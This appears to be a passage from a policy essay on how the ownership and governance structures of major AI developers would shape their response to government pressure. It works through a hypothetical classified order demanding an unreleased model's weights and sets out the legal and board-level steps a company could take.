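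Google DeepMind has much less independence. Alphabet owns all of it and can replace its head. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned down DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure. A government that wanted DeepMind's models would approach Google, which has cloud contracts to protect and has spent years fighting Justice Department antitrust cases. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so its directors would need a business reason to refuse, though the company could easily afford to lose one contract.

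At xAI the decision is essentially Elon Musk's. The company gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and Musk holds SpaceX shares with extra votes. The government is one of SpaceX's biggest customers, so each side can hurt the other. When Musk and President Trump quarrelled in June 2025, Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then dropped the threat within hours without needing anyone else at SpaceX to agree.

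| Developer | Who could be pressed | Who could be replaced or outvoted | Effect of a 10 per cent state stake with ordinary votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive, and trustees through their employers | The trust's directors could dismiss the chief executive; founders outvote the public | About 5 per cent of general votes, or 10 if the founders deadlock |
| OpenAI | Chief executive, and the Foundation through its tax exemption | The Foundation can replace any director | No say over who the directors are |
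| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, through its other businesses | Alphabet can replace DeepMind's head | Little, while Page and Brin vote together |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX's contracts | Musk can replace xAI's managers | Little, while Musk keeps his extra votes |

An ordinary shareholding would therefore give the state little formal control over any of the four, though a government could own enough shares in Anthropic or OpenAI to sue over how directors had balanced their duties. Shares with special rights would give it much more control. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto a decision to refuse defence work. A company offering the government a stake should settle what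 rights come with it before discussing its size.

### What investors have been told

Anthropic is unusually direct with its investors about the risks it faces from government. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, and lists nationalisation among the political ones. Anthropic warns that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers could delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. It also says its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) also reports warnings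 of lost revenue and disruption to the business.

Alphabet's annual reports discuss AI more generally, as a source of new regulation and legal liability. That is natural for a company that makes most of its money from advertising, but shareholders can learn little from the reports about what Alphabet would do if the Pentagon demanded DeepMind's model weights.

These warnings make it harder for an investor to claim later that the company hid the danger. They don't authorise any particular response or specify who would choose one.

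A listed company also has to decide what to tell investors after it receives an order. No general rule requires it to announce every government order, but it can't mislead investors, and anyone who knows about an important secret order can't trade its shares. A clause of the 1934 securities law excuses a company from some accounting and record-keeping duties when the head of a national security agency, acting with the president's authority, directs this in writing. The clause doesn't excuse fraud, so the company still couldn't publish a false statement to protect the secret.

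### When an order forbids telling the board

Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and its top lawyer had obeyed a secret order the previous year to scan customers' incoming email. They had engineers build the program without involving the security team, which found it within weeks and at first thought hackers had broken in. The security chief, Alex Stamos, left. Yahoo called the report misleading, but it shows a risk any developer would face. Staff who don't know about an order may accidentally disrupt the work of carrying it out, or mistake that work for an attack and shut it down.

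The Defense Production Act has no general gag clause. But officials can classify an order they write, and then only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read it. When a company gets a facility clearance, which lets it handle classified information, the government clears a few senior people and the board passes a resolution excluding its other members from that information. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, so some of its directors have presumably already agreed not to see such an order.

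Its trustees might have the same problem. According to loops, Anthropic's charter before the listing required the company to notify the trust before certain acts, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. A classified order to hand over the weights could make giving that notice a crime. Federal law would prevail over the charter, so the trust would lose its chance to object in the kind of situation its founders designed the trust for.

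A company could prepare by getting security clearances for two or three directors, ideally including one chosen by each group that elects the board. Delaware law lets a board give most of its powers to a committee, even one with a single member, and the other directors may rely on the committee's judgment in good faith. But the government decides who gets a clearance and can revoke it, and judges rarely review its reasons. In April 2025, Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had contradicted him about the 2020 election, and suspended clearances at the company where Krebs worked. Officials could exclude an inconvenient director from classified discussions in the same way. Directors who get clearances easily tend to be former officials, who may be too ready to agree with the government.

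Recipients of a secret order can usually show it to a lawyer, as they can with FBI national security letters. If the order is classified, the lawyer needs a clearance, so the company should have a cleared lawyer on retainer. It should also consider how the law firm would respond to government pressure. In 2025 Trump issued orders against several large firms that had worked for his opponents, suspending their lawyers' clearances and threatening their clients' government contracts. Trial judges struck down the orders against the four firms that sued, but nine others made deals with the White House. The company would be safer with two firms, at least one of which doesn't depend on government business.

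The board can also delegate decisions before the government issues any order. A resolution could let the top lawyer go to court with one director's agreement, let the chief executive suspend a service for 72 hours, and bar anyone from releasing model weights without the cleared committee's approval. This is lawful as long as the board can take the powers back. But an executive who signs something beyond his authority may still bind the company if the other side reasonably believed he was entitled to sign. He may also comply with the government even when the resolution forbids it, because the resolution can't protect him from prison.

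Finally, some companies publish a "warrant canary", a notice that they have never received a certain kind of order, and stop publishing it if one arrives. Reddit dropped its canary from a report published in March 2016, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. An AI developer could publish a monthly statement that no government had ordered it to hand over model weights.

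Nobody knows whether this is legal in the United States. A company can argue that the First Amendment stops the government from forcing it to repeat something false. Prosecutors can answer that deliberately removing the statement communicates the secret just as a press release would. In a related case in 2023, an appeals court held that officials could stop Twitter from publishing the exact number of national security demands it had received. A canary is also easy to misread, because a cautious new lawyer might remove it when nothing has happened. It might be worth having for the public's sake, but directors and trustees need a better way of finding out.

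### An order on a Friday evening

Suppose two officials walk into a publicly traded AI developer's Washington office at 5.30 p.m. on a Friday and hand its security officer a classified order under the Defense Production Act. The order demands a copy of an unreleased model's weights by noon on Sunday. The company has until 11.30 p.m. to accept or reject it, because the Commerce Department's rules allow deadlines as short as six hours in an emergency. When the order arrives, it is 2.30 p.m. at the company's San Francisco headquarters and 10.30 p.m. in its London office.

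The security officer's first job is to check that the order is real, because a fake one would be an effective way to steal a model. She calls the department on a number from the company's own records. To read the order to someone in San Francisco, she needs a secure line, and that person needs a clearance.

By 6.30 p.m. she should have reached these people:

- the top lawyer and the cleared outside lawyer
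- the chief executive
- at least two members of the cleared committee
- the person who controls access to the weights, and an engineer who can copy them or block a copy
- a contact at the cloud company that stores them, which may have received an order of its own, if the company's lawyer agrees that the secrecy rules allow the call

If the usual engineer is a foreign citizen or has no clearance, the plan needs a deputy who can take over without an explanation. The company tells its London office that access to the model is frozen for maintenance only if that is true. Otherwise, it gives no reason.

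| Decision | Can the company reverse it? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more time, the legal authority, and permission to tell the full board | Yes | Top lawyer |
| Freeze all copying of the weights | Yes | Head of security |
| Reject the order on a ground the rules allow | Mostly, by accepting later | Top lawyer and one cleared director |
| Ask a court to suspend the order | Yes, by withdrawing the case | Top lawyer and one cleared director |
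| Suspend a public service | Partly, since some customers won't return | Chief executive, for 72 hours |
| Hand over the weights | No | Cleared committee |
| Delete the weights | No | Nobody, once the order has arrived |

The committee meets at 7.30 p.m. and takes the reversible steps. Before the deadline, the company rejects the order in writing, on the ground that it has never supplied its weights to anyone. The outside lawyer asks the court's emergency judge for a temporary restraining order and files the classified parts through the court's security staff.

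On Saturday morning officials direct the company to accept anyway, and from then on wilful disobedience is a crime. If the judge suspends the order, the weights stay where they are. If she hasn't ruled by Sunday morning, the company could offer to deliver an encrypted copy and leave the key with the court. It must describe this as a proposal, so that the judge doesn't take it for a trick like Lavabit's unreadable keys. If the officials and the judge both refuse, the committee has to hand over the weights under protest, because the directors cannot lawfully choose anything else.

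Meanwhile, somebody should be talking to the government. The export-control order of 12 June also arrived on a Friday, and Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against it. By Sunday Hegseth was boasting on social media that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Anthropic wasn't yet listed, but a listed developer would also have to stop everyone who knew about the order from trading, and its securities lawyers would have to decide before the market opened on Monday whether its published statements were still accurate.

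Nearly all of this depends on earlier work. The clearances take months, and the board has to pass the resolution, appoint the committee and retain the lawyers while it can still discuss them freely. The court papers should already be drafted, with blanks for the date and the statute. The company also has to know where every copy of the weights is.

The decision-making group also needs deputies. If five people are essential and each has a 90 per cent chance of answering within an hour, the chance of reaching all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. With an equally reachable deputy for each, it rises to about 95 per cent, provided that a shared flight or company event doesn't make several people unreachable at once. The board could test these guesses with an unannounced drill on a Friday evening.
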